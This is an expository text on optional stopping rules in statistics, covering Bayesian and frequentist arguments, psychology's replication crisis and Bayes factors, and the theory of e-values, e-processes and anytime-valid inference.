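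To test Steele's explanation, suppose a coin toss, rather than the experimenter, decides between a fixed sample and sampling until the result is significant, and it picks the second. The choice of rule is then no evidence of anyone's beliefs, but an experimenter who follows the rule will still reject every true null hypothesis. An error statistician would object just as strongly, so Steele's explanation can't account for that objection, though it may well explain why other people are suspicious.

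### A regulator and two scientists

Gandenberger agrees with Savage that noninformative stopping rules do not change posterior probabilities, but he argues that they can still affect a Bayesian's decisions. In his example, two scientists test the same drug. Mammona wants the drug on the market whether or not it works, so she treats patients until the likelihood ratio in its favour reaches a target or she has treated 1,000. Charis wants approval only if the drug works, and she fixes her sample size in advance. The regulator, Krino, has to decide which drugs to approve.

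If Krino treats equal likelihood ratios equally, scientists like Mammona will learn that they benefit from stopping at the target. His policy affects which experiments they run, and he may prefer the kind Charis runs.

This example uses some of Gandenberger's figures. Patients recover with probability 6/7 if the drug works and 3/7 if it doesn't, so each recovery doubles the likelihood ratio and each failure divides it by four. Suppose that half of all drugs work, and that the harm of approving a useless drug is eight times the benefit of approving a good one. Krino then breaks even at a ratio of 8. If Charis treats ten patients, she reaches that ratio when at least eight recover. The table shows the results for 1,000 drugs that work and 1,000 that don't.

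| Krino's policy and the resulting trial | Good drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charis's ten patients, ratio of at least 8 | 838 | 20 | about 680 |
| Mammona stops at a ratio of 8 | 1,000 | 125 | 0 |
| Mammona stops at a ratio of 64 | 1,000 | 16 | about 875 |

Mammona's first plan is worth nothing to Krino because she always stops at the point where he is indifferent, whereas Charis's trial often goes well past that point. Gandenberger says that, in general, Krino should demand more from trials like Mammona's if the extra mistakes, weighted by how bad they are and by how probable he thinks it is that the drug is useless, outweigh the extra correct approvals. Krino may then refuse such trials altogether, which Gandenberger sees as a partial Bayesian justification for frequentist practice. In this example, however, Krino does better by raising his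 threshold to 64. Mammona would still choose her own kind of trial if she thought the drug had an even chance of working, and Krino would approve more good drugs and fewer useless ones than with Charis's trial.

Fletcher objects that Gandenberger, like Steele, traces the worry about stopping rules to disingenuous experimenters. Honest scientists can also stop too early because they trust small samples too much, and their experiments are unreliable whatever their motives. Gandenberger could answer that Krino's policy affects honest scientists too, since they also learn which designs get approval. But this answer is still about future experiments, while Fletcher's claim is about the evidence from a finished one.

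Gandenberger imagines a lone survivor of an apocalypse who has the disease and finds a supply of the drug and one of the trial reports. No scientist will ever respond to the survivor's decision. Gandenberger concludes that the survivor should ignore the stopping rule, and that frequentists have little to offer against this except a shaky intuition.

With the figures above, he is right. Of the 1,125 drugs that reach a ratio of 8 under Mammona's plan, 1,000 work, so the odds are 8 to 1, exactly what the likelihood ratio implies when half of all drugs work. The survivor would gain nothing by allowing for Mammona's persistence. But the calculation assumes only two possible recovery rates, both fixed in advance. If Mammona had chosen the rival rate to suit her results, a reported ratio of 8 would no longer imply those odds, and the survivor would need the patients' records and a prior over the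 possible recovery rates.

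## Optional stopping in psychology and the dispute over Bayes factors

Gandenberger's survivor can ignore the stopping rule because there are only two possible recovery rates, both fixed in advance. Psychologists are rarely in that position, since they usually want to know whether an effect exists at all. Around 2011, many of them began to doubt their methods. Some well-known results had failed to replicate, a few researchers had made up their data, and the psychologist Daryl Bem had published experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. Extrasensory perception had also prompted some of the first worries about optional stopping, in 1940, and this crisis revived them.

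### Ten more participants per group

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, reported a real experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, according to their birth dates (p = 0.040). A song can't change anyone's date of birth, but the researchers got this result by exploiting the flexibility that psychologists usually had in collecting and analyzing data.

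They then simulated several kinds of flexibility. In one simulation, a researcher compares two groups of 20 people and stops if the difference is significant at the 5 percent level. Otherwise, the researcher adds 10 people to each group and tests again. If there is no real difference, this produces a false positive 7.7 percent of the time, about half as often again as the nominal 5 percent. (Two equally spaced looks would give 8.3 percent. The rate is slightly lower here because the first 20 people make up two thirds of the final group, so the two tests agree more often.)

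Testing more often raises the false positive rate further. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests after each additional person per group and gives up at 50 gets a false positive 22.1 percent of the time. Starting with 20 people per group reduces this to 16.3 percent. Simmons and his coauthors had talked to many colleagues who thought the effect was trivial.

"False-Positive Psychology" proposed requiring researchers to choose a stopping rule before collecting data and report it in the article. The rule could be arbitrary, such as collecting as many observations as possible before the end of the semester. Readers would then at least know which p-value to calculate. But a researcher could meet the requirement as worded by planning to stop at the first significant result, and an unadjusted p-value would still be misleading.

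### What researchers admit to

In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published a survey of questionable research practices. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities and got 2,155 responses. They asked respondents whether they had ever engaged in each of ten practices, two of which concerned when to stop collecting data. One was deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether the results were significant. The other was stopping earlier than planned because they had found the result they were looking for.

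Some respondents had an incentive to be honest. The researchers promised to give more to a charity of the respondent's choice if a scoring formula rated the answers as more truthful. In this group, 58 percent admitted to the first practice and 22.5 percent to the second, compared with 56 and 16 percent of the others. Sanborn and Hills, in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, cite the higher figures as evidence that optional stopping may be quite common. (The figure of about 70 percent that Simmons and colleagues quote is closer to the survey's estimate of how many had really done the first, which was 72 percent and drew partly on respondents' guesses about their colleagues.)

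A yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish someone who did this once from someone who does it in every experiment. The same team asked 133 people at a conference about 25 practices and let some of them answer with a frequency instead of yes or no. Of the admissions from that group, 64 percent were "once or twice". The question about collecting more data also didn't cover whether respondents had corrected their p-values. Most of those who admitted to either practice thought it was defensible.

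Later surveys give different estimates of how common questionable practices are, partly because their definitions of prevalence differ. In the American survey, about two thirds of respondents had at least once failed to report all of a study's outcome measures. In 2016, Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz asked German psychologists differently worded questions, used another definition of prevalence and got a figure below 10 percent for the same practice. A 2017 replication of the American survey in Italy found 48 percent. These figures are for a different practice, but they suggest that the 58 percent for optional stopping might also have been very different if the question had been worded differently.

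Erica Yu and three colleagues studied how researchers decide when to stop, using a game in which players ran simulated two-group experiments on a limited budget and tried to earn promotion or tenure. Players could see a p-value after 20, 35, 50, 60 and 70 people per group, and decide each time whether to continue. Of the 314 researchers who finished, only 15 percent consistently stuck to a sample size chosen in advance, although 42 percent said this was their policy in their own work. About 57 percent used low or high p-values to decide when to stop.

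Many players stopped when the results looked unpromising. Among those who monitored the data, more than 80 percent continued when the p-value fell from 0.11 to 0.06, but only 45 percent continued when it rose from 0.11 to 0.14. In the team's simulations, researchers who stopped early for p-values either at or below 0.05 or at or above 0.25 had a false positive rate of about 7 percent. Those who stopped early only for high p-values had a rate below 5 percent, but they also missed more real effects.

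Players may have been more careless in a game than they would be in a laboratory. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that most researchers ignore their results until a planned sample is complete.

### Stopping on a Bayes factor

Some psychologists recommended Bayes factors as a solution, partly because a Bayes factor doesn't depend on the stopping rule. Yu's team objected that Bayes factors from experiments with data-dependent stopping were not interpretable, because their simulations showed that stopping rules change how often each value of the Bayes factor occurs.

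In a more careful argument, Sanborn and Hills accepted that the Bayes factor keeps its Bayesian meaning, but showed that experimenters can sometimes use optional stopping to get the evidence they want. The familiar limit, that a Bayes factor of k for a false hypothesis occurs at most one time in k, assumes that the other hypothesis is true and simple. They investigated cases where this assumption fails.

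In their first example, the two hypotheses are that a coin lands heads three times in four and that it does so one time in four. The Bayes factor for the first is 3 to the power of heads minus tails, as in Savage's urn. If the coin is actually fair, both hypotheses are false, and each toss is equally likely to raise or lower the lead of heads over tails. Two experimenters who favour opposite hypotheses, each willing to toss the coin up to 100,000 times, are both almost certain to reach a Bayes factor of at least 10 for the one they favour.

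Optional stopping can also produce a verdict for the hypothesis that is further from the truth. If the probability of heads is 0.55, the coin is closer to the heads-biased hypothesis, but an experimenter who wants the opposite verdict can keep flipping until tails are three ahead. The chance of this ever happening is (0.45/0.55)³, or about 55 percent.

Sanborn and Hills found much the same in a more realistic case. Psychologists have long debated whether forgetting follows an exponential or a power-law curve. In a simulation where the true curve was an equal blend of one exponential and one power-law curve, an experimenter who tested between 20 and 200 people could get a Bayes factor of 100 for either curve more than half the time.

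Their second example compares a fair coin with a coin of unknown bias, for which all probabilities of heads are equally credible. If the coin is fair, the limit applies, and an experimenter who wants evidence of bias reaches a Bayes factor of 10 at most one time in ten. The limit does not apply if the coin is slightly biased and the experimenter wants to call it fair. With a 0.55 probability of heads and up to 200 tosses, this experimenter is more likely to get a Bayes factor of 10 for fairness than an experimenter who wants the correct verdict is to get one for bias.

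As with the flies, averaging over every possible bias weakens the case for bias. A typical result for the 0.55 coin is 110 heads in 200 tosses, which favours the fair coin by about 4 to 1. But it takes far more tosses to get strong evidence for the fair coin than against it. Seven heads in a row favour bias by 16 to 1, while an even split favours fairness by 10 to 1 only after at least 156 tosses.

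### Rouder's simulations

Jeffrey Rouder, a psychologist who had helped develop default Bayes factors, answered both teams in the same journal. In *Optional stopping*, Rouder (2014) argued that they had judged Bayesian statistics by a frequentist standard. He proposed checking instead whether the posterior odds match how often each hypothesis is true. For example, among all experiments that yield posterior odds of 3.5 to 1 for the null hypothesis, the null should be true 3.5 times as often as the alternative.

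He simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, each with ten observations. He then collected the experiments whose posterior odds were about 3.5 to 1 for the null hypothesis. The null hypothesis was true in 3,072 of them and false in 858, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

Next, he let each experiment continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or until it had 25 observations. The odds now clustered around 10 to 1, so their distribution looked very different. But at each value of the odds, the ratio of true to false null hypotheses still matched those odds, apart from simulation error. It also matched when he stopped experiments at a p-value below 0.05, even though this rule raised the type I error rate of the ordinary test to 11.5 percent.

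A calculation with the two biased coins shows how Rouder and his critics can both be right. Suppose we run 1,000 experiments with each kind of coin and count those that end with exactly three more heads than tails, a result that gives a Bayes factor of 27 for the heads-biased coin.

| | Heads 3/4 of the time | Heads 1/4 of the time | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss five times | 396 | 15 | 156 |
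| Toss until heads lead by three | 1,000 | 37 | 1,000 |

Waiting for heads to get three ahead raises the number of tails-biased coins that produce this misleading result from 15 to 37. But it also raises the number of heads-biased coins that produce the same Bayes factor from 396 to 1,000, so the ratio stays at 27 to 1, allowing for rounding. Sanborn and Hills asked how often a given coin produces a Bayes factor of 27, whereas Rouder asked how often each hypothesis is true when the Bayes factor is 27.

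Rouder's ratio doesn't include the fair coin because neither hypothesis allows for it. He considered a similar case, in which the hypotheses were a small positive effect and an equally small negative one, and the true effect was zero. When an experimenter stopped at odds of 10 to 1 for the positive effect, those odds occurred twice as often as odds of 10 to 1 for the negative effect. Rouder blamed the choice of hypotheses and said the posterior odds contained no useful information in this case. That seems right, but researchers who compare two theories often don't know whether they are in this situation.

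Both teams of critics replied together in *Reply to Rouder (2014)* (Sanborn, Hills and colleagues, 2014). They found his demonstration convincing and called Yu's earlier claim "clearly an overstatement", but they still thought researchers should care how easily an experimenter can get a large Bayes factor. Journals reward strong evidence for surprising claims. If psychologists came to regard optional stopping as safe, they might seek out the questions on which strong evidence is easiest to produce, and many of their results would later turn out to be wrong.

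This resembles Gandenberger's argument about the regulator, whose policy affects which trials scientists run. It gives editors a reason to ask about stopping rules, but it doesn't show that readers should discount a Bayes factor from a finished experiment.

### When the effect doesn't come from the prior

Rouder also tested an alternative hypothesis that allowed many effects. He drew a new effect from the prior for each simulated experiment, and the posterior odds again matched. De Heide and Grünwald (2020) questioned this step in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*. They agreed with Rouder's mathematics but pointed out that it guarantees correct odds only on average over the prior.

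They compare posterior odds to a weather forecast. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. But suppose the forecast is 30 percent every day, and it rains on 10 percent of summer days and 50 percent of winter days. The forecast is right on average over the year, but too high in summer and too low in winter. Posterior odds that are right on average across many effects can likewise mislead a psychologist who studies only one.

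In their main example, wheat grows to an average height of 1 metre, and a researcher tests whether a new fertilizer changes this. The researcher uses a Bayesian version of the t-test, the usual test for a mean when the standard deviation is unknown. When de Heide and Grünwald drew the fertilizer's effect from the test's prior, the odds were correct with or without optional stopping. They then fixed the average height with fertilizer at 1.3 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The odds were somewhat wrong with ten observations and much further off when the researcher stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. Experiments that stopped early tended to overstate the evidence for an effect.

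We can calculate the size of the problem in a simpler version, where the standard deviation is known to be 1 and the prior for the effect is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose half of all experiments have no effect and half have an effect of 0.3. After ten observations, the Bayes factor is 10 if their sum is 8.8 above or below the value expected with no effect. The higher sum is 8.9 times as probable with the effect as without it, and the lower sum only 0.05 times as probable. The two sums are equally probable when there is no effect, so the true odds of an effect are the average of these two ratios, about 4.5 to 1. The next table gives the true odds for other effects and sample sizes when the reported odds are 10 to 1.

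| Size of the effect | After 5 observations | After 10 | After 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 3.0 |

These odds are the same whether the researcher planned on ten observations or stopped at the tenth because of the results, since the stopping term cancels. So the error comes from the prior. Optional stopping affects how often researchers report 10 to 1 at each sample size. With an effect of 0.3, a researcher who stops as soon as the odds reach 10 to 1 will sometimes stop after five observations, when the true odds are only 2.6 to 1.

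As with the mixed urn, Bayesians who really believe the prior can accept such errors, and de Heide and Grünwald agree. But most psychologists who use Bayes factors choose a default prior, usually because it is convenient or has good mathematical properties.

The usual default prior for the t-test is a Cauchy distribution, which gives a lot of probability to very large effects. De Heide and Grünwald imagine corn that normally grows to 2 metres. If the standard deviation is 1 metre, the standard Cauchy prior gives about a 1 in 20 chance that a new fertilizer will raise the average height to 8 metres or more. Nobody believes fertilizers behave this way, so it is little reassurance that the odds would be correct on average if they did.

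### Priors that change with the experiment

Some default priors cause a further problem because they depend on the design. The Jeffreys prior, a common default for a coin's probability of heads, gives extra weight to values near 0 and 1. If the number of tosses is fixed, it assigns a probability of about 12.8 percent to values below 0.01 or above 0.99, and only 1.3 percent to values between 0.49 and 0.51.

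Someone who believed this prior would accept a bet that pays 11 cents in the first case and costs 100 cents in the second, because they would expect to gain about 0.13 cents on average. Several Bayesians were willing to use the prior for testing, but when De Heide and Grünwald asked them if they would take the bet, most said no. The formula also gives a different prior under a different stopping rule, as it did for the two biologists and their flies.

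Another default prior, used for estimating how an outcome changes with a dose, depends on the doses in the experiment. Suppose a researcher fertilizes 20 pots of wheat at doses of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2, plans to repeat all the doses in another 20 pots, and checks the results after three of those. The prior could be based on the 23 pots so far or the planned 40. With the formula de Heide and Grünwald give, the prior for 23 pots is about 7 percent wider than the one for 40. The difference is small here, but it means there is no single prior from which to draw effects for Rouder's check. If the researcher uses the planned 40 and later adds more pots, the earlier prior was wrong by the same reasoning.

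These priors limit how many of the Bayes factors in actual use are invariant to the stopping rule. They don't refute the claim of invariance, which was always limited to priors that don't depend on the rule.

### Where error control survives

In the t-test, the unknown standard deviation, σ, causes no trouble. The null hypothesis is composite because it fixes the mean but allows any σ. The usual prior for σ is proportional to 1/σ, which gives the same weight to the range from 1 to 2 as to the range from 2 to 4. Statisticians call it a right-Haar prior, and like a flat prior it is improper.

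Hendriksen and colleagues proved that, with this prior, the Bayesian t-test limits the type I error rate under every stopping rule. If the null hypothesis is true, the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 20 at most 5 percent of the time, whatever σ is. The argument relies on the units of measurement. Suppose the null hypothesis is a mean of zero:

1. Changing from metres to centimetres multiplies every observation by 100, and with this prior it leaves the Bayes factor unchanged. The Bayes factor therefore depends only on the ratios between observations.
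2. If the true mean is zero, those ratios have the same distribution whatever σ is.
3. For the ratios, the null hypothesis therefore acts as a simple hypothesis, and Ville's inequality applies.

The posterior odds are also correct for every value of σ, without averaging, as long as the effect, measured in standard deviations, comes from its prior. But no prior on the effect gives a comparable guarantee for every effect size, so the same t-test can limit false positives at every stopping time and still overstate the odds for a particular small effect.

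The method doesn't extend to every test. When researchers compare success rates in two groups, the null hypothesis is that both groups have the same unknown rate. Changing units can't turn a rate of 10 percent into 50 percent. De Heide and Grünwald report that the default Bayes factor for this comparison doesn't keep the error guarantee. They recommend e-values to researchers who want to stop at any point and still limit type I errors.

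Optional stopping can reduce the number of observations needed for a t-test. De Heide and Grünwald describe simulations by Felix Schönbrodt and colleagues in which researchers collect at least 20 observations and then stop once the Bayes factor reaches 7 in either direction. If the true effect is at least 0.3 standard deviations, fewer than 4 percent of experiments wrongly favour the null hypothesis. The average sample is considerably smaller than an ordinary t-test needs for the same error rates.

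### Detectives and drifting effects

Other Bayesians have continued to defend the stopping rule principle. Wagenmakers, Gronau and Vandekerckhove (2019) point out in *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* that a detective never adjusts the evidence in a murder case to allow for when the investigation might have ended, and that spam filters and children learning to speak make no such adjustment either.

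The comparison works well for learners who update their own beliefs. It is less convincing for a court, which has to consider both the strength of the evidence in a single case and how often its procedures convict innocent people. If detectives stopped investigating as soon as their favourite suspect looked guilty, a court might reasonably ask for stronger evidence before convicting.

Wagenmakers and colleagues also acknowledge the problem Sanborn and Hills found when both hypotheses are false. If a researcher compares a positive effect with a negative one and the true effect is zero, the Bayes factor wanders, and a patient researcher can wait until it favours either one. If the researcher instead tests zero against a nonzero effect, the evidence increasingly favours zero. This is a good reason to include the null hypothesis, though including it helps only if the truth is among the hypotheses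 the researcher thought of.

The statistician Andrew Gelman has different reservations. In *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis* (2014), he says that a Bayesian can keep adding data until a result appears, but should allow for changes over time. For example, students who volunteer early in a semester may respond more strongly than those who volunteer late. If so, a researcher who stops after a strong start and assumes the effect is constant will overestimate it. Gelman adds that the stopping rule matters when researchers check a model by comparing real data with simulated data, because the simulation has to follow the same stopping rule as the experiment.

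He blames most of the remaining trouble on researchers who calculate a posterior and then make a decision that isn't Bayesian, such as claiming an effect whenever the 95 percent interval excludes zero. A Bayesian should instead weigh the possible gains and losses from each action. In the comments below his post, Gelman agrees that many people mix methods this way and says that Bayesians should therefore probably worry more about stopping rules.

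One commenter tried to construct a case in which a fixed threshold is the correct Bayesian decision. In this case, taking a drug gains 5 units if it helps and loses 95 if it harms, so it is worth taking only if the probability that it helps is above 95 percent. Gelman replied that these values make no sense and that they should ultimately reflect money, lives or quality of life. Another commenter thought a realistic example wouldn't be hard to find, but that it would be difficult to find one in which all benefits are equally good and all harms equally bad.

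Even in this case, a researcher who stops as soon as the probability reaches 95 percent does no harm on average if the prior is right. Of every 20 such drugs, 19 help and one harms, so the total gain of 95 balances the loss of 95. If the researcher chose the prior for convenience, the gains and losses may not balance.

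## E-processes: evidence with an error guarantee at any stopping time

The e-values that de Heide and Grünwald recommended extend the betting interpretation of likelihood ratios to composite null hypotheses. The theory took shape from 2019, when de Heide, Grünwald and Wouter Koolen released the first version of a paper on "safe testing". Glenn Shafer, Vladimir Vovk, Ruodu Wang, Aaditya Ramdas and others developed closely related ideas over the next few years.

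Ramdas and colleagues wanted methods for people who will look at their data whatever statisticians tell them. They mention Dana Carney, the lead author of a 2010 study that seemed to show benefits from "power posing". She later disavowed its conclusion, partly because her team had checked the results along the way. The team ran about 25 people, then ten, then seven, then five, which at the time just seemed like a way to save money.

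### The betting game

The game behind likelihood ratios also works with more general bets. The bettor again starts with 1 unit and, before each observation, designs a ticket that costs 1 unit and pays an amount that depends on the result. The payoff can't be negative, and it must average at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The bettor spends everything on these tickets and reinvests whatever comes back, so their wealth after n observations is the product of the payoffs:

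Eₙ = S₁(x₁) × S₂(x₂) × … × Sₙ(xₙ)

A bettor may use earlier results to choose a ticket, but not the result that determines its payout. If the null hypothesis is true, nobody can expect to make money this way. A large profit is therefore a reason to doubt the hypothesis, and as Ramdas and colleagues write, "more money is more evidence that the odds do not reflect reality".

The payoff from one round is an e-value, the observed value of a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. A round can be one coin toss or a whole clinical trial. The running wealth is an e-process, a sequence of nonnegative statistics whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time.

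To see why stopping doesn't help, take the bettor who puts three quarters of their money on heads and the rest on tails. Suppose they quit as soon as they are ahead, or after three tosses. If the coin is fair, the game can end in four ways:

- Heads first, with probability 1/2. The bettor quits with 1.5 units.
- Tails, heads, heads, with probability 1/8. The bettor quits with 1.125.
- Tails, heads, tails, with probability 1/8. The bettor has 0.375.
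- Two tails first, with probability 1/4. The bettor ends with 0.25 on average.

The bettor finishes ahead in five games out of eight, but the average is still exactly 1.

The same holds for any stopping rule, because quitting is the same as betting nothing from then on, and the average amount of money held after any number of rounds is at most 1. If the game has no time limit, the average is still at most 1 when games that never stop are counted as zero, because the amount held is never negative.

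Chugg and colleagues point out that this last step requires nonnegative wealth. The bettor in our game meets this condition because they can't borrow. A gambler who could borrow without limit could double the stake after every loss and be certain of finishing 1 unit ahead at the first head.

In his 1947 review of Wald's book, Barnard asked for statisticians to work alongside scientists and discuss with them after each batch of data whether to stop, continue or change the experiment. The bettor can do any of these without having planned it, as long as they choose each ticket before seeing its result.

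### Separate e-values at each sample size

Suppose a trial with 50 patients gives promising but inconclusive results, and the researchers' boss then pays for another 30 patients. If the first batch gives an e-value of 4 and the second gives 6, the researchers can multiply them to get a combined e-value of 24. E-values allow this optional continuation even if the boss's decision depends on the first result, because the researchers can treat the second batch as a new bet.

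Ordinary p-values don't combine this way. Researchers can turn a p-value into an e-value with a formula such as 1/(2√p), but Chugg and colleagues warn that the result is usually weak. With this formula, a p-value of 0.1 becomes an e-value of 1.6, and an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of 0.000625.

Optional stopping within a batch requires more than a valid e-value for every possible sample size, because the sequence of e-values might still not be an e-process. Suppose the e-value after one coin toss is 2 if the toss was heads and 0 if it was tails, and the e-value after two tosses is 2 if the *first* toss was tails and 0 if it was heads. Each averages 1 for a fair coin. But an experimenter who stops after one toss if it is heads, and after two otherwise, always ends with 2. The two e-values don't come from the same series of bets, since a bettor who lost everything on the first toss couldn't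 have 2 units after the second.

*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that the problem also affects a more natural method. The analyst divides the likelihood of the best-fitting coin by that of a fair coin, then scales the ratio down so that it averages 1 at each sample size if the coin is fair. After two tosses, the scaled ratio is 1.6 if they match and 0.4 if they don't. After three, it is 2.77 if they all match and 0.41 otherwise. An experimenter who stops after two tosses if they match, and otherwise tosses once more, gets an average of 1.005. The excess over 1 is tiny, but it means the sequence is not an e-process.

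This can also happen in tests that compare success rates between groups. Ramdas and colleagues note that the fastest-growing e-values for each sample size don't form an e-process in these tests if the analyst learns the success rates under the alternative hypothesis from the data. They do form one when those rates are fixed in advance, so the analyst can construct an e-process for each possible alternative and then average them.

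### The smallest wealth across many games

If the null hypothesis is composite, the analyst imagines a separate game against each of its members, all using the same data, and reports the smallest wealth.

Suppose the null hypothesis says that the proportion of white-eyed flies is either 0.5 or 0.6. A bettor plays a separate game against each value, starting each game with one unit spread evenly over all proportions from 0 to 1. After nine white-eyed flies out of 12, the bettor has 1.43 units in the game against 0.5 and 0.54 in the game against 0.6. The analyst reports the smaller amount, 0.54. Whichever of the two values is true, the report is never more than the wealth in the game against that value. That wealth averages at most 1 at any stopping time, so the report does too.

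A single game against all the members together may be impossible to win. Take the null hypothesis that the tosses of a coin are independent, with the same unknown probability θ of heads. A ticket that pays a for heads and b for tails must satisfy

θa + (1 − θ)b ≤ 1

for every θ from 0 to 1. Setting θ to 1 shows that a is at most 1, and setting it to 0 shows that b is at most 1. So the bettor can never gain anything, even if heads and tails alternate perfectly. With separate games, the ticket against each θ has to be fair only for that θ, and the smallest wealth can grow.

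### Three ways to choose the bets

Mixtures, which Ville and Robbins had already used, divide the initial unit among several rivals. If the null hypothesis is a fair coin and the weights are equal over all probabilities of heads, the wealth after w heads in n tosses is

2ⁿ w! (n − w)! / (n + 1)!

If every toss is heads, the wealth goes 1, 1.33, 2, 3.2, 5.3, 9.1, 16 and 28.4, so it first passes 20 at the eighth toss. An experimenter who wants a 5 percent error limit can then reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

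Another way is to learn from the past. Before each observation, the bettor uses the earlier results to estimate a distribution, q̂, and bets on it. If p is the probability under the null hypothesis, the wealth is

Eₙ = [q̂₁(x₁)/p(x₁)] × [q̂₂(x₂)/p(x₂)] × … × [q̂ₙ(xₙ)/p(xₙ)]

The estimated probability of heads must stay strictly between 0 and 1. A bettor who uses the plain proportion of heads so far will bet everything on heads after one head, and the first tail will then leave them with nothing to bet. Adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record avoids this and reproduces the equally weighted mixture.

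Bets learned from earlier data can also test very broad hypotheses. Suppose every observation is between 0 and 1, and the null hypothesis says only that their mean is μ. Chugg and colleagues describe a ticket that pays 1 + λ(x − μ) for an observation x, where the bettor chooses λ from the earlier data, within limits that keep the payoff nonnegative. The payoff averages 1 for *every* distribution with mean μ, so the same game can test all of them at once. With μ = 0.5 and λ = 1, observations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 multiply the bettor's wealth by 1.4, 1.2 and 0.7, for a total factor of about 1.18.

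Universal inference, which Larry Wasserman, Ramdas and Sivaraman Balakrishnan introduced in 2020, handles composite null hypotheses in general. It divides the bettor's predictions by the highest probability that any member of the null hypothesis gives the data:

Uₙ = [q̂₁(x₁) × … × q̂ₙ(xₙ)] / max over p in the null hypothesis of [p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ)]

The bettor has the least money against the member that gives the results the highest probability, so this formula gives the smallest wealth directly. The bettor has to predict each result before seeing it, while the analyst fits the null hypothesis after seeing the results. If the analyst also fitted the bettor's predictions to those results, the error guarantee would no longer hold.

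We can use universal inference to test whether a coin's tosses are independent. Suppose the bettor gives the first toss even odds, then bets as if the probability of heads depends on the previous toss, weighting all possible values of these probabilities equally. If heads and tails alternate, the bettor's smallest wealth across all fixed probabilities of heads is 17 after ten tosses and 27 after 11. The experimenter can therefore reject independence after the 11th toss, whatever the probability of heads.

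However, Chugg and colleagues report that, at a fixed sample size and with a simple alternative, the e-value from universal inference is never larger than another e-value, the "numeraire", and is sometimes smaller. But numeraires for successive sample sizes generally don't form an e-process.

### From wealth to p-values and intervals

An anytime-valid p-value is 1 divided by the highest wealth so far. If the null hypothesis is true, Ville's inequality guarantees that the probability of this p-value ever falling to 0.05 or below is at most 5 percent. The guarantee holds even though the p-value stays at its lowest value when the wealth later falls. For example, after eight straight heads, the equally weighted mixture gives a p-value of 0.035. If four tails follow, the wealth drops to 0.64, but the p-value stays at 0.035.

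A bettor can't report the highest wealth reached so far as an e-value, because over a long game that peak may average far more than 1. If the chance of ever reaching c is close to 1/c for every large c, the average peak is infinite. The bettor who had 28.4 units and now has 0.64 must therefore report 0.64 as the current e-value.

A 95 percent confidence sequence again keeps every candidate value against which the bettor has less than 20 units. With nine white-eyed flies out of 12 and equal weights, the sequence runs from 0.34 to 0.97, compared with 0.43 to 0.95 for the usual exact interval for a fixed sample of 12.

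### The hidden martingale

The sequential methods so far all use nonnegative martingales or something close to them. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*. A method is admissible if no other method with the same guarantee sometimes does better and never does worse. They proved that, for a simple null hypothesis, the admissible e-processes are exactly the nonnegative martingales with an average starting value of 1.

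The proof turns any e-process into a fair game that is at least as good:

1. At each point, work out the highest average value that an experimenter could still get by choosing when to stop. This is never below the current value, because the experimenter could stop now.
2. This best average can only fall over time, on average, since an experimenter who has waited can no longer stop earlier.
3. Add back the average loss at every step. The result is a martingale that is never below the original e-process.

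A sequential test also defines a fair betting game. The bettor's wealth at any point is the chance, given the data so far, that the test will eventually reject a true null hypothesis, divided by the test's type I error rate. For example, the biologist who plans to catch 12 flies, and rejects equal proportions if ten or more have white eyes, has an error rate of 79/4096. The corresponding bettor starts with 1 unit, has about 45 if the first nine flies all have white eyes, and finishes with either about 52 or nothing.

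The theorem can help us identify wasteful methods. Suppose the null hypothesis is that observations are symmetric about zero. An established method multiplies the bettor's wealth by exp(x − x²/2) after each observation x, which loses money on average under the null. We can instead multiply the wealth by exp(x) divided by the average of exp(x) and exp(−x). This payoff is exactly fair under the null, because x and −x are equally probable, and it is never smaller than the old one. An observation of 2 nearly doubles the wealth under the new method but leaves it unchanged under the old one.

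However, admissibility is a low standard. A bettor who never bets always has 1 unit, and this constant wealth is an admissible e-process but useless as evidence. A random number between 0 and 1, drawn before the experiment and never updated, is also an admissible anytime-valid p-value. No martingale in the betting game produces that p-value, so the theorem for p-values uses a related process based on the largest possible future value instead of the average.

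With a composite null hypothesis, every admissible e-process is the minimum of a family of martingales, at least when the hypothesis's members satisfy a technical condition. But such a minimum isn't always admissible. Ramdas and colleagues imagine two hypotheses that differ only about something irrelevant, with the observations normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under both. If one bettor backs a positive mean against the first hypothesis and another backs an equally large negative mean against the second, at least one of them is always losing. The smaller of their two fortunes therefore never rises above its starting value of 1, even though either bettor could have played alone against both hypotheses.

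The theorem also applies only to methods that have an error guarantee at every stopping time, and it gives no reason to want that guarantee.

### What the guarantee costs

At any sample size, an anytime-valid test needs more extreme data to reject the null hypothesis than a test designed for that size alone. The table shows how many heads each test needs to reject a fair coin at the 5 percent level. The fixed-size test is two-sided, and the anytime-valid test uses the equally weighted mixture.

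| Tosses | Fixed-sample test | Wealth of at least 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 17 |
| 50 | 33 | 36 |
| 100 | 61 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 532 | 556 |

Ramdas and colleagues say that confidence sequences tend to be 1.5 to 2 times as wide as ordinary intervals, so matching an ordinary interval's width takes roughly two to four times as much data.

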